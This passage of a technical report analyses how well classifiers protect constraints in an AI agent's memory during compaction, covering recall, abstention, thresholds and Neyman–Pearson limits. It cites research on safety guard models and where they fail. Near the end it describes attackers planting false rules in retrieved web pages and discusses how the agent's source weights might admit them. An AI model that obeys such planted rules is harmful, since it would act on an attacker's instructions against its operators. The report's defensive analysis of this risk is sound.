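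Estimating a recall of 0.93 to within 3 percentage points would take about 280 constraints. Constraints make up 12.3% of items in these configurations, so people would have to label about 2,300 randomly chosen items to find that many.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, show how a small test can change a decision. They studied classifiers that screen exchanges with chatbots for harmful content. In one experiment they added disinformation to a stream of exchanges and measured Llama-Guard-3, an openly available classifier from 2024. It caught 76% of the 678 unsafe items. Sandoval and Topcu then scored the same classifier on two smaller sets drawn from this material:

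| Unsafe items in the set | Recall | 95% interval | Result against a minimum of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 573 | 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.80 | Pass |
| 47 | 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.83 | Fail |

Each unsafe item in the smaller set changed recall by more than two points, and two more correct answers would have turned the failure into a pass.

Other safety classifiers can have much lower recall. *RAG-Safe* describes a small content moderation test in which systems that look up similar examples before deciding found 44% of unsafe content. A redesign to favour recall raised this to about 56%. Finding harmful content is a different task from finding constraints, so these figures and the 76% for Llama-Guard-3 don't predict how many rules a memory classifier would miss.

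### Who decides what counts as a constraint

Confidence intervals account for chance, but not for wrong labels. The reference labels for the 200 real items came from gpt-5.4-mini, which was also one of the classifiers tested and part of the cascade. If a model fails to recognize a certain kind of rule, its labels omit those rules, so the test does not count them as misses. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of classifiers built on gpt-5.4-mini measure the model's consistency with itself.

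They also had a person relabel the set. Measured against this person's labels, gpt-5.4-mini had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.77. The two agreed on whether an item was a constraint in 95% of cases. These figures fit the following counts, which also support the inference that the model had labelled 30 items as constraints:

| | Model: constraint | Model: not a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: constraint** | 23 | 3 |
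| **Person: not a constraint** | 7 | 167 |

The comparison on real configurations treated the three constraints in the top right as ordinary items, so flagging them counted against a classifier and missing them did not. It also recorded seven misses for a classifier that agreed with the person about the seven items in the bottom left.

The 95% agreement is inflated because most items are obviously not constraints. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The model labelled 15% of items as constraints and the person 13%, so by chance they would agree on 0.15 × 0.13 + 0.85 × 0.87, or about 76% of items. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

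Across all five types, kappa was only 0.45. Most of the disagreements were about whether a code snippet was a procedure or a belief, so they did not affect the recall of constraints.

The human labels are better evidence than the model's own, but they come from one annotator. They contain only 26 constraints, so the 95% interval for gpt-5.4-mini's recall of 0.88 is about 0.70 to 0.98.

The choice of labels can reverse a result. Sandoval and Topcu developed a method for correcting a classifier's likely mistakes, and used GPT-5-Nano to decide which answers were right. By its labels, the method improved all six combinations of classifier and dataset. By human labels, it improved four and made two worse. The largest decline was for WildGuard, another safety classifier. After the correction, its decisions matched GPT-5-Nano's labels more often (94.5%, up from 93.2%) but matched the human labels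 less often (95.7%, down from 98.7%). WildGuard had been trained on much of this dataset, which may explain why it matched the human labels so closely before the correction.

GPT-5-Nano agreed fairly well with people, with a kappa of 0.77 on the dataset where both declines occurred and 0.84 on the other. That agreement was too low to show whether a change of one or two points was an improvement.

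Combining several sources of labels is less risky. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets, using several language models and human adjudication. This reduces dependence on any one model, although models with similar training may still make the same mistakes.

### Why checking flagged items does not measure recall

Measuring a classifier's recall requires labels for at least a sample of the items it did not flag. Reading every flagged item would give the exact precision, but it would reveal none of the 32 misses in Zerhoudi and colleagues' test of 2,000 items.

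The same problem affects statistics that software collects automatically. Sandoval and Topcu point out that when a classifier misses harmful content, the number of items it blocks does not change. A steady number of flags in an agent's memory could mean either that nothing has changed or that the memory contains new rules the classifier cannot recognize.

The classifier's own confidence may not reveal the misses either. Sandoval and Topcu trained small statistical models, called probes, to estimate when a safety classifier was wrong. One version used only the classifier's confidence score, while another used its internal calculations. The table shows the share of previously missed unsafe items that each version found, for three of the six combinations:

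| Classifier and dataset | Using confidence | Using internal calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 81% |
| Llama-Guard-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF | 22% | 70% |
| WildGuard on WildGuardMix | 3% | 29% |

For two of these classifiers, the confidence score gave little help in finding misses, because they had labelled many harmful items as safe with high confidence. Using the classifiers' internal calculations revealed more of the misses, but it also raised the share of safe items that Llama-Guard-3 blocked on PKU-SafeRLHF from 4.9% to 8.0%.

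Few operators could use this method with SafetyMargin as published. The method needs access to the classifier's internals, and OpenAI offers gpt-5.4-mini only as a remote service. An operator could run an open model instead, but would then have to measure that model's recall.

A second classifier can also miss the same items as the first. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that used an outside classifier to find gaps in a safety filter. If the outside classifier also missed a kind of attack, the system could not detect that gap. At Sangfor, the security company whose filter was studied, gaps involving new kinds of harmful content were discovered mainly through customers. One bank, for example, noticed that the filter was letting through requests for help with gambling.

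### When the text changes

A recall figure applies only to text that resembles the test data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of software that blocks unsafe actions by agents, states this requirement precisely. With enough labelled violations, an operator can set the classifier's threshold to keep the average miss rate below a chosen limit, but only if those violations are exchangeable with those the agent meets later, meaning that both behave like random draws from the same source. Someone who rewords a violation to avoid detection breaks this condition. A hospital might also break it by adopting a classifier tested on programmers' configuration files.

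A classifier can perform much worse on data that differs from its training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes one team's entry in a competition that included a safety-classification task. The team trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, which scored 0.834 on validation data similar to its training data but 0.448 on the competition's test data, which differed. The team's other trained classifiers also did much worse on the test data.

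The team did better by splitting the task into two simpler decisions. They used a language model to decide whether a request was harmful, and more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages to decide whether the response contained a refusal. This approach scored 0.66 and came third. Fixed patterns were useful here because refusals often use standard phrases. They would be much less useful for declarative constraints, which have no characteristic wording.

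A change of source does not always cause such a drop. Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested their feature-based classifier on 500 turns from LongMemEval, a benchmark of conversations with assistants. Its F1 score for constraints stayed at about 0.88, while its average F1 across all five types fell by three points. Recall for constraints may still have fallen, because a rise in precision can keep F1 stable. The researchers still advise refitting the classifier before deployment, because private company data may differ from the public repositories they used.

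Average recall can also hide a complete failure on one kind of item. Ming and colleagues found that Sangfor's filter tended to classify most of the material from an unfamiliar threat as harmful, or most of it as harmless. New categories of harm were especially hard to notice when their wording looked ordinary, and fixed benchmarks could not reveal the problem because they contained no examples of those categories. A classifier for agent memory could fail in the same way if a company started storing a new kind of rule as plain facts.

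Software can detect such changes, but it usually needs many examples. Sandoval and Topcu simulated a gradual change by adding one new category of harmful content at a time to a stream of exchanges. Their monitor detected all ten categories in every run, typically when the new category had reached about 11.5% of the stream. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no change. In longer tests that added several categories in succession, it missed two of the later ones. The changes were artificial, and the experiment covered only one classifier. Ming and colleagues look for groups of at least 30 unusual conversations, which people then review. These methods suit a service with thousands of requests, but an agent's memory may contain only one rule of an unfamiliar kind.

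Another approach is to train a second model to predict when a safety filter is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests this on types of data that the second model had not seen in training, and measures the gain in accuracy over assuming that every decision by the filter is correct. With a version of the second model that needs little compute, the gain was 14.4 percentage points for Granite Guardian but only 1.2 points for GPT-OSS. Versions that gave a language model examples in its prompt gained 10.1 to 25.8 points. The second model generally helped less when the filter was more accurate to begin with.

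## Sending uncertain items to the protected side

A classifier that must label every item will sometimes be close to guessing. It can instead be allowed to abstain, giving no label when its confidence is too low. TypeCompact then treats the item as a constraint and keeps it word for word. This recovers constraints the classifier was unsure about, but not those it mislabelled with high confidence.

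### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow proposed abstention in a 1957 paper on character recognition. The classifier could either name a character or reject it, for instance so that a person could read it. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) credits Chow's paper as the first to propose abstention.

*Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) gives the rule in its usual form. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when c is smaller than that, so the classifier should:

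**abstain if p < 1 − c**

In TypeCompact, the drawback of abstaining is that some items are protected unnecessarily and take up space. If that were a twentieth as bad as a wrong label, Chow's rule would have the classifier abstain whenever its confidence was below 0.95. But the rule treats all wrong labels as equally bad, and in an agent's memory missing a constraint is far worse than mistaking a preference for a belief.

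### One item's path through the cascade

Zerhoudi and colleagues built a cascade that abstains only after three attempts to label an item. Suppose the item is "Customer exports stay on the EU servers", a rule about where data may go.

1. The software tries patterns for constraints, procedures, past events and preferences, in that order. The first match settles the type, but this sentence matches none.
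2. The encoder compares the sentence with its labelled examples. It finds "belief" the closest type, with a confidence of 0.48. This is below 0.55, so the sentence goes to gpt-5.4-mini.
3. The language model also chooses "belief", with a confidence of 0.36.
4. Because this is below 0.40, the software puts the sentence in the hard lane as a constraint.

The sentence would have gone to the soft lane as a belief if the confidence had been 0.60 in the second step or 0.45 in the third. Some rules may not reach the encoder at all. The patterns for past events include the word "recently", so "The patient recently developed a penicillin allergy" would apparently count as an episodic item at the first step. The software could then replace it with a placeholder.

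The 0.40 threshold is low for a safety mechanism. Under Chow's rule it would be right only if protecting an item unnecessarily cost 60% as much as labelling it wrongly. It may also select the wrong items. If confidence means the probability of the most likely type, the cascade would treat these two items from a user's message as follows:

| Item | Constraint | Belief | Preference | Other types | Result |
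|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Soft lane, as a belief |
| B | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.24 | Hard lane, by abstention |

Item A is 19 times as likely as item B to be a constraint, but only item B is protected. The classifier abstains on B because it is uncertain whether B is a belief or a preference, even though either label would send it to the soft lane.

### What abstention can recover

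Let u be the share of misses on which the classifier's confidence is low enough for it to abstain. If R is recall without abstention, recall with it is:

**R + u(1 − R)**

The example memory from earlier has 1,000 items and 123 constraints, of which the classifier misses nine. Suppose it was uncertain about four of these and confident about the other five. Suppose also that it abstains on 36 unflagged items that are not constraints. The software then protects 40 more items:

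| | Without abstention | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints protected | 114 | 118 |
| Other items protected | 34 | 70 |
| Items in the unflagged pool | 852 | 812 |
| Misses | 9 | 5 |
| Recall | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Expected constraints lost after five rounds | 8.7 | 4.8 |

The last row assumes, as before, that half the items in the soft lane survive each round. For a configuration with 12 constraints, the chance that none is missed rises from about 40% to about 60% if errors are independent.

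The split of the nine misses into four and five is invented, and the benefit depends entirely on it. If the classifier had assigned high confidence to all nine misses, the software would keep 36 or more extra items and recover no misses. Random abstention is a useful comparison, and *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderation models, uses it as a baseline. Protecting 40 unflagged items chosen at random would recover 0.4 misses on average, and confidence is worth using only if it does clearly better than that.

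### The published test

In Zerhoudi and colleagues' test on real configurations, the cascade's recall was 0.93 without abstention and 0.90 with it, while its F1 score for constraints fell from 0.80 to 0.73. If the set contained 30 constraints, the counts were:

| Version | Constraints found, out of 30 | Other items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Cascade with abstention | 27 | 17 | 61% |

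Recall differed by one item, so the test shows no measurable gain but does not prove harm. Abstention alone should not reduce recall, because treating more items as constraints can only add flags. Something else must have differed between the two versions or in how the researchers scored them. For example, gpt-5.4-mini may have given different answers in the second run.

The test was also unlikely to show a gain, because the reference labels came from gpt-5.4-mini and the cascade abstains only after querying the same model. If the model slightly favours "belief" for an item that a person would call a constraint, the reference label is probably "belief" too, so protecting the item counts as an error instead of a recovered miss. A better test would start with constraints labelled by people and record the classifier's confidence in each one it missed.

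### Why classifiers can miss factual statements with high confidence

"Patient is allergic to penicillin" fits Zerhoudi and colleagues' definition of a belief exactly, so a classifier can confidently label it a belief even though it is a constraint. The classifier's confidence measures how well a sentence fits a category and is a poor guide to the harm that losing the sentence could cause.

Zerhoudi and colleagues did not publish confidence scores for the misses, but the phrasing test gives some indirect evidence of confident misses. The cascade found five fewer of the 50 factual rules than gpt-5.4-mini alone. If the model answered consistently, an earlier stage must have settled at least five of the cascade's 24 misses.

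SafetyMargin, which scores the harm from losing an item, missed only five of these rules. For this kind of miss, changing the question the classifier answers is likely to help more than abstaining when its answer to the original question is doubtful.

The share of misses that are uncertain can vary greatly between classifiers. At the rates Sandoval and Topcu measured for probes using only confidence, an operator with nine misses would recover about six with Beaver, two with Llama-Guard-3 and none with WildGuard.

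### How reliable confidence scores are

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size.

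*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares the calibration of guard models, classifiers that detect harmful content. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.0875, which means its confidence differed from its accuracy by almost nine percentage points on average. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate models, but their confidence was less reliable. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more errors with confidence above 90%, the errors abstention is least likely to catch. *Safety-Flag* cites an earlier audit of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks that also found overconfidence.

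These results concern harmful content, and Zerhoudi and colleagues published no calibration figures for their memory classifiers. Even an ECE figure would not separate misses from mistaken flags. Most items in an agent's memory are not constraints, so a classifier could have a low ECE and still be badly overconfident about the few that are.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would confidently reject some items that it should have flagged. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show that adding up each automatically rejected item's probability of being a positive gives the expected number of misses. If each of the 812 items in the unflagged pool has a 0.6% chance of being a constraint, about five of them will be constraints, even though the classifier was 99.4% confident in rejecting each one.

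Recalibration adjusts confidence scores to match observed accuracy. For a choice between "constraint" and "not a constraint", the usual methods keep items in the same order, so missed constraints don't move ahead of harmless items. Abstention depends on the classifier being less confident about its misses than about its correct labels.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) reports a similar result for software that chooses between a complex model and a simpler one. Recalibration reduced expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06, but changed the share of cases sent to the simpler model by at most 2.5 percentage points. The quality of the scores' ranking mattered more than their calibration.

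### Adding a statistical guarantee

*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) shows that a classifier with calibrated probabilities that abstains whenever its confidence is below 90% will be right at least 90% of the time when it answers. The guarantee weakens when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

A second approach doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, test the abstention rule directly on labelled data:

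1. Collect a random sample of items from the same source as the items the classifier will see later, and label them correctly. This is the calibration set.
2. Fix a confidence threshold. Count the items on which the classifier would give an answer, and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. With 95% confidence, this is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few errors.
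4. Use the threshold only if the bound is within the error budget, which is the highest error rate the operator will accept.

If the classifier's true error rate is 5%, the chance that it makes no errors on m answered items is 0.95ᵐ. This falls below 5% at m = 59, so 59 correct answers in a row are enough to support an upper limit of 5% on the error rate with 95% confidence.

Badshah and colleagues applied the method to language models that judge whether answers to factual questions are correct. When a model was too uncertain, the software searched the web and asked it again. If the model was still too uncertain, it abstained. The average error rate stayed within the error budget in all 32 combinations of models and datasets. With a budget of 20%, the search raised the share of questions in the HotpotQA dataset that one model answered from 5% to 74%.

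Part of that gain came from the second prompt itself, which raised the share to 57% even with no search results in it. A memory classifier could also take a second look with more context, such as a list of the agent's tools, before the software resorts to the hard lane. Someone would have to test whether the added context helps more than the new prompt alone.

The guarantee applies to a threshold chosen in advance. If the software tries hundreds of thresholds on the same calibration set, one may pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues do not correct for this in their main results. With a strict correction, the share of questions answered on the Natural Questions dataset fell from 82% to 5% for the same model and budget. The researchers consider the correction much too strict because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same items.

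Testing thresholds in a fixed order can avoid the correction, provided the software starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step and stops at the first failure. Uddin and colleagues appeal to this principle, but their algorithm starts with the loosest threshold and continues past failures until a threshold passes. The principle does not cover that procedure, so their guarantee needs a different justification.

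### What happens without a confidence bound

A common shortcut is to choose the loosest threshold whose measured error rate on the calibration set is within the budget. The true error rate is likely to exceed the budget about half the time, because the measured rate can be above or below the true one. Searching for the loosest threshold that passes makes this worse, because it favours thresholds whose measured error rate is low by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this shortcut in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using 200 calibration items and a 5% error budget. The error rate on new data exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were in the data.

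With an exact upper bound and a correction for searching over thresholds, the error rate never exceeded the budget in these trials, but the classifier answered on fewer than 1% of items. At the 90% confidence level that Zhou and Wang used, a single fixed threshold needs 45 error-free answers to support a 5% limit. Searching 200 thresholds raises this to 149. A classifier that abstained this often would send nearly all of an agent's memory to the hard lane and leave little to compact.

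The bounds also failed when the new data came from groups not used for calibration. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups, calibrated on three and tested on the other three. With the two tighter bounds they tried, the error rate should have exceeded the budget in at most 10% of trials. It exceeded the budget in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with at most 1% when they mixed all six groups in both sets.

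A similar test used detectors of AI-generated images, with an error budget of 20%. The error rate exceeded the budget in every trial where the test data included images from all three of the hardest image generators, and in none where the data included images from at most one of them. Rules phrased as facts could be a similarly difficult group for a memory classifier calibrated mostly on commands.

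### Why a low error rate does not guarantee high recall

These guarantees limit the error rate across all the items the classifier labels, not the share of constraints it misses. Without abstention, the classifier makes 43 errors in 1,000 decisions on the example memory, with nine misses and 34 mistaken flags. Its error rate is 4.3% and its recall is 93%. If all 43 errors were misses, the error rate would still be 4.3%, but recall would be 65%.

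High recall does not guarantee a low error rate either. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 items would have a recall of 100% and an error rate of 87.7%.

Limiting errors only among unflagged items gives some information about recall. If the unflagged pool has A items and at most a share α of them are constraints, there are at most αA misses. With N constraints in total:

**recall ≥ 1 − αA/N**

For the 852 unflagged items and 123 constraints in the example, a 5% limit guarantees a recall of only about 65%. A recall of at least 95% would require a limit of about 0.7%. The operator would also need to know roughly how many constraints the memory contains.

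A more direct method applies the same upper bound to a random sample of true constraints. If the classifier catches all 59 constraints in the sample, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Constraints made up 12.3% of items in real configurations, so people would need to label about 480 random items to find 59.

### The hard lane or a human reviewer

Many systems send uncertain cases to people. Muric and Minton study a version with two thresholds. The software accepts cases that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a reviewer. Moving the lower threshold down reduces misses but gives the reviewer more to read. Any true case still below it is missed because the reviewer never sees it.

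In their simulations, reviewing more cases brought smaller and smaller improvements. They also applied the method to scores from a real system that matches records referring to the same person or thing. Reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs gave an estimated F1 score above 0.985. They had no correct labels for these pairs, so the estimate assumes that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes.

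Of the 40 uncertain items in the example memory, a perfect reviewer would keep the four constraints in the hard lane and release the other 36 items to the soft lane. A reviewer who recognized 90% of constraints would keep an average of 3.6. Sending all 40 items to the hard lane keeps all four constraints without review, but it also keeps the 36 harmless items. Human review therefore saves memory space but does not recover more constraints. Neither option recovers the five constraints that the classifier confidently missed.

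People could review a configuration file before the agent starts work, but a rule that arrives during an overnight task may need protection before anyone is awake to read it. The software could put such items in the hard lane immediately and release the harmless ones after a review.

Joren and colleagues reduce the reviewer's work by asking about specific features instead of the final label. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer abstains because it is only 62% confident. A doctor then confirms two visible features of the lesion, and the model uses those answers to reach a decision. For an agent's memory, a reviewer could answer a similarly narrow question, such as whether any of the agent's tools could cause harm if the agent lacked a particular fact.

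## Lowering the decision threshold

Zerhoudi and colleagues also suggest lowering the threshold at which the software flags an item as a constraint. This avoids one weakness of abstention. In the earlier comparison, the abstention rule protected item B, which has a 2% chance of being a constraint, but not item A, which has a 38% chance. A threshold of 0.3 would protect only item A. Zerhoudi and colleagues do not report how much recall a lower threshold would add.

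### What a lower threshold gains and costs

The example memory has 1,000 items of equal length, including 123 constraints. Suppose it also has 287 procedures, which matches their share in real configurations. The procedures take up space in the hard lane too. A budget of half the original length has room for 500 items.

The table shows what different thresholds might do. The scores behind it are invented and favourable, because most of the missed constraints score higher than most harmless items.

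| Threshold | Constraints flagged | Other items flagged | Recall | Places filled, with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 114 | 34 | 93% | 435 |
| 0.3 | 117 | 39 | 95% | 443 |
| 0.1 | 119 | 50 | 97% | 456 |
| 0.02 | 121 | 92 | 98% | 500 |
| 0.01 | 122 | 161 | 99% | 570 (UNSAFE) |
| 0 | 123 | 590 | 100% | 1,000 (UNSAFE) |

The third column leaves out procedures because flagging them takes no extra space. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 recovers three constraints and uses eight more places. Further reductions recover fewer constraints and use more space. At a threshold of zero, the software flags everything, so recall is perfect but the memory is as long as before.

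Real scores could be much less helpful. If the classifier was confident about five of its nine misses, as in the earlier abstention example, those five would score near zero. A threshold low enough to recover them would leave no room for compression.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

One way to choose a threshold is to assign a loss to each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an item is a constraint, C_keep the loss from keeping a harmless item, which wastes space, and C_miss the loss from leaving a constraint unflagged.

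If the software flags the item, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_keep. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when the second figure is larger, so the software should:

**flag if p > C_keep / (C_keep + C_miss)**

If a miss is 99 times as bad as an unneeded flag, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, which gives the fewest errors overall.

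A threshold chosen to minimize total errors can miss many of the items that need protection when those items are rare. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two overlapping bell curves of scores, where the protected class is half as common as the other. The threshold with the fewest errors misses 25.7% of the protected class, against a target of 5%. If the protected class made up 12.3% of items and the curves stayed the same, the threshold with the fewest errors would miss about 49% of it.

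The cost-based rule needs calibrated probabilities. If items that score 0.005 are constraints 3% of the time, a threshold of 0.01 will leave out many items that it should keep. SafetyMargin's score estimates how much riskier an action would become without the item, not the probability that the item is a constraint. An item that is certainly a constraint would score only 0.3 if leaving it out raised the risk by 30 percentage points. Before applying the rule, an operator would have to measure how often items with each score turn out to be constraints.

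Lowering the threshold may not flag any more items if the classifier gives only a few distinct scores. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. GPT-4o's lowest score above zero was 0.1, so thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1 would flag the same emails.

When the gaps between scores are this large, a small reduction in one kind of error can greatly increase the other. Bista and colleagues limited false alarms instead of misses, so they raised thresholds. Keeping GPT-4o's false alarms below 1% reduced its recall from 89% to 56%. Averaging three answers per email produced 105 different scores and a recall of 73% within the same limit. These are older models, and nobody has published the distribution of SafetyMargin's scores, but averaging several calls would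 be simple to try.

To use the rule, an operator must also judge how much worse a miss is than an unneeded flag. An operator who considers a miss nine times as bad would set the threshold at 0.1, while one who considers it 999 times as bad would set it at 0.001. A single ratio also treats all constraints alike, although losing a rule about drug allergies is worse than losing a small spending limit.

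The weight given to a miss should also reflect the chance that compaction removes the missed constraint. If half of missed constraints survive in the soft lane, the ratio falls from 99 to 49.5 and the threshold rises to about 0.02.

### The budget as a hard limit

The downside of keeping an item depends on how full the memory is. At a threshold of 0.5, the 148 flagged items and 287 procedures in the example fill 435 of the 500 places. The remaining 65 places must hold shortened versions of the other 565 items. Flagging another 65 items would leave no room for the soft lane, and flagging one more would make TypeCompact return UNSAFE.

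Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, point out that when a search selects documents for people to review, selecting too many adds work but destroys no information. In an agent's memory, however, unneeded flags push out beliefs and preferences that the agent may need. They also leave less space in the soft lane, so items the classifier still misses are more likely to be lost.

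The budget therefore limits the rate of false flags. Catching all nine missed constraints would use nine of the 65 free places and leave 56 for harmless items. Adding the 34 harmless items that the software already flags gives 90 out of 590, or about 15%. A threshold that catches every constraint but flags more than 15% of these harmless items is unusable at half length.

With a smaller budget, lowering the threshold may not be possible. In the example, even a perfect classifier would need 410 places, 123 for constraints and 287 for procedures, but there are only 250 at a quarter of the original length.

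Procedures take up most of the hard lane, and Zerhoudi and colleagues' definitions allow them to be reworded if they still run the same way. Shortening the example's procedures by a quarter would free about 72 places and more than double the room for new flags. But any constraint that the classifier mistook for a procedure would then lose its word-for-word protection.

Real items also differ in length. A ten-token line with a 5% chance of being a constraint takes far less space to keep than a 200-token passage with the same chance. When space is short, the software could favour items with a high probability per token instead of applying one threshold to all items.

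Zerhoudi and colleagues' measurements suggest that the budget seldom runs out at half length. Constraints and procedures exceeded a density of 40% in only 1.4% of configurations, and TypeCompact returned UNSAFE in 28% of those, or about one in 255 of all configurations.

The 1.4% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. In the labelled sample, constraints were 12.3% of items and procedures 28.7%, or 41% together. If density means the share of items, a typical configuration should have a density near or above 40%. The paper does not state the unit, but density may instead mean the share of tokens, since the paper compares it with a token budget. Constraints and procedures would then have to be shorter than other items on average, and the example memory would overstate how full the hard lane is. The 1.4% must also come from a larger set than the 50 configurations in the main test,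 since 1.4% of 50 is less than one.

Documents that consist mostly of rules can be shortened much less. TypeCompact's version of the retail policy in τ-bench kept 22 constraints and six procedures word for word, and was 85% as long as the original. With a strict budget of half the length, the result would probably have been UNSAFE even without a lower threshold.

### Different thresholds for different sources

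The source weights described earlier give each source its own threshold, θ/w, where θ is the general threshold and w is the source's weight. Zerhoudi and colleagues do not publish the value of θ for this step, so the table uses 0.5 as an illustration. The last column applies the cost-based rule in reverse, to show how serious each threshold treats one kind of mistake as being relative to the other.

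| Source | Weight | Probability needed for a flag | Implied cost of a miss, if an unneeded flag costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Developer instructions | 1.25 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| User messages | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Tool output | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Retrieved documents | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.2 |

For retrieved documents, the weights make sense only if an unneeded flag is five times as bad as a miss. That could be true of a web page written by an attacker, because each false rule the software flagged would survive every compaction, and 65 of them would fill the example's free space.

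A low weight for retrieved documents is unlikely to suit a hospital's own safety manual, which also reaches the agent through retrieval. Attackers can phrase a false rule as a plain command with "never", which classifiers recognize easily, while a real rule in the manual may be phrased as a statement of fact and score lower. The weights could therefore exclude the real rule and admit the false one. If the threshold θ were above 0.6, no retrieved item could reach it, however certain the classifier was. Giving an organisation's own documents a higher weight than web pages would reduce the problem.

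Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the weights only in retrieval, running 50 queries against the retailer's policy mixed with 1,000 scientific documents. Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant flagged constraints that appear in the first k results.

| Method | First 5 | First 10 | First 20 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity only | 34% | 44% | 69% | 93% |
| TypeRetrieve without weights | 40% | 57% | 96% | 100% |
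| TypeRetrieve with weights | 40% | 58% | 93% | 100% |

Each query had an average of 12 relevant constraints, so five results could contain at most about 42% of them. The weights reduced recall by three points at 20 results and made almost no difference elsewhere. That drop may be noise, since the similarity search scored 67% in another of the paper's comparisons and 69% in this one.

Zerhoudi and colleagues say that the weights reduced the number of constraints placed ahead of other results, but do not say by how much. Their test included no planted rules, so it does not show whether the weights stop them. It also counted only constraints the classifier had already flagged, so it does not show how many real rules the weights would exclude.

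### Setting a limit on the miss rate

An operator may find it easier to choose an acceptable miss rate than to put a price on a miss. Neyman–Pearson classification, which takes its name from two statisticians, limits the more serious kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, developed a version for any classifier that gives scores. Applied to constraints, it works as follows:

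1. Choose the classifier and stop changing it.
2. Collect a random sample of n true constraints that played no part in training or choosing the classifier, and score them.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Using the lowest score as the threshold misses none of the sample, using the second lowest misses one, and so on.
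5. For each option, calculate the chance of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were α. Use the highest threshold for which this chance is at most δ.

The safest option, the lowest score, works only if (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ. The sample therefore needs at least this many constraints:

**n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)**

The table gives this minimum for several targets. The last column estimates how many randomly chosen items people would have to label to find that many constraints, if constraints make up 12.3% of items.

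| Highest miss rate | Confidence | Constraints needed | Items to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 29 | 240 |
| 5% | 90% | 45 | 370 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 480 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 2,430 |
| 0.4% | 95% | 748 | 6,080 |

The last row corresponds to the recall of 0.996 calculated earlier for a file of 12 constraints.

At these minimum sizes, the lowest-scoring constraint sets the threshold. If the classifier gives one of the 59 a score of 0.002, the threshold can be no higher than 0.002, and the hard lane may overflow. A larger sample allows some misses. With the 246 constraints in Zerhoudi and colleagues' human-labelled set, the threshold could miss six (2.4%) and still support a limit of 5%.

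The gap between 2.4% and 5% allows for chance variation in the sample. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets. Their method kept the true error rate below 5% in at least 95% of them, while relying on the measured rate did so in only about half.

Lowering the threshold can cause many false alarms when the classes are hard to separate. Tong and colleagues also applied the method to 6,365 historical records used to predict state-led mass killings, only 60 of which preceded a mass killing. They concluded that a miss rate of up to 20% might be reasonable for an analyst willing to accept false alarms on up to 40% of the records that did not precede one.

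The minimum applies only to the constraints in step 2. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that the amount of training data does not affect the guarantee, but better training can reduce false flags. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses the method and sets both α and δ to 10% by default, which lowers the minimum to 22.

The method assumes that the sampled constraints are independent and come from the same source as future ones. Fifty-nine rules from five files by the same programmer would be much weaker evidence than 59 from different files.

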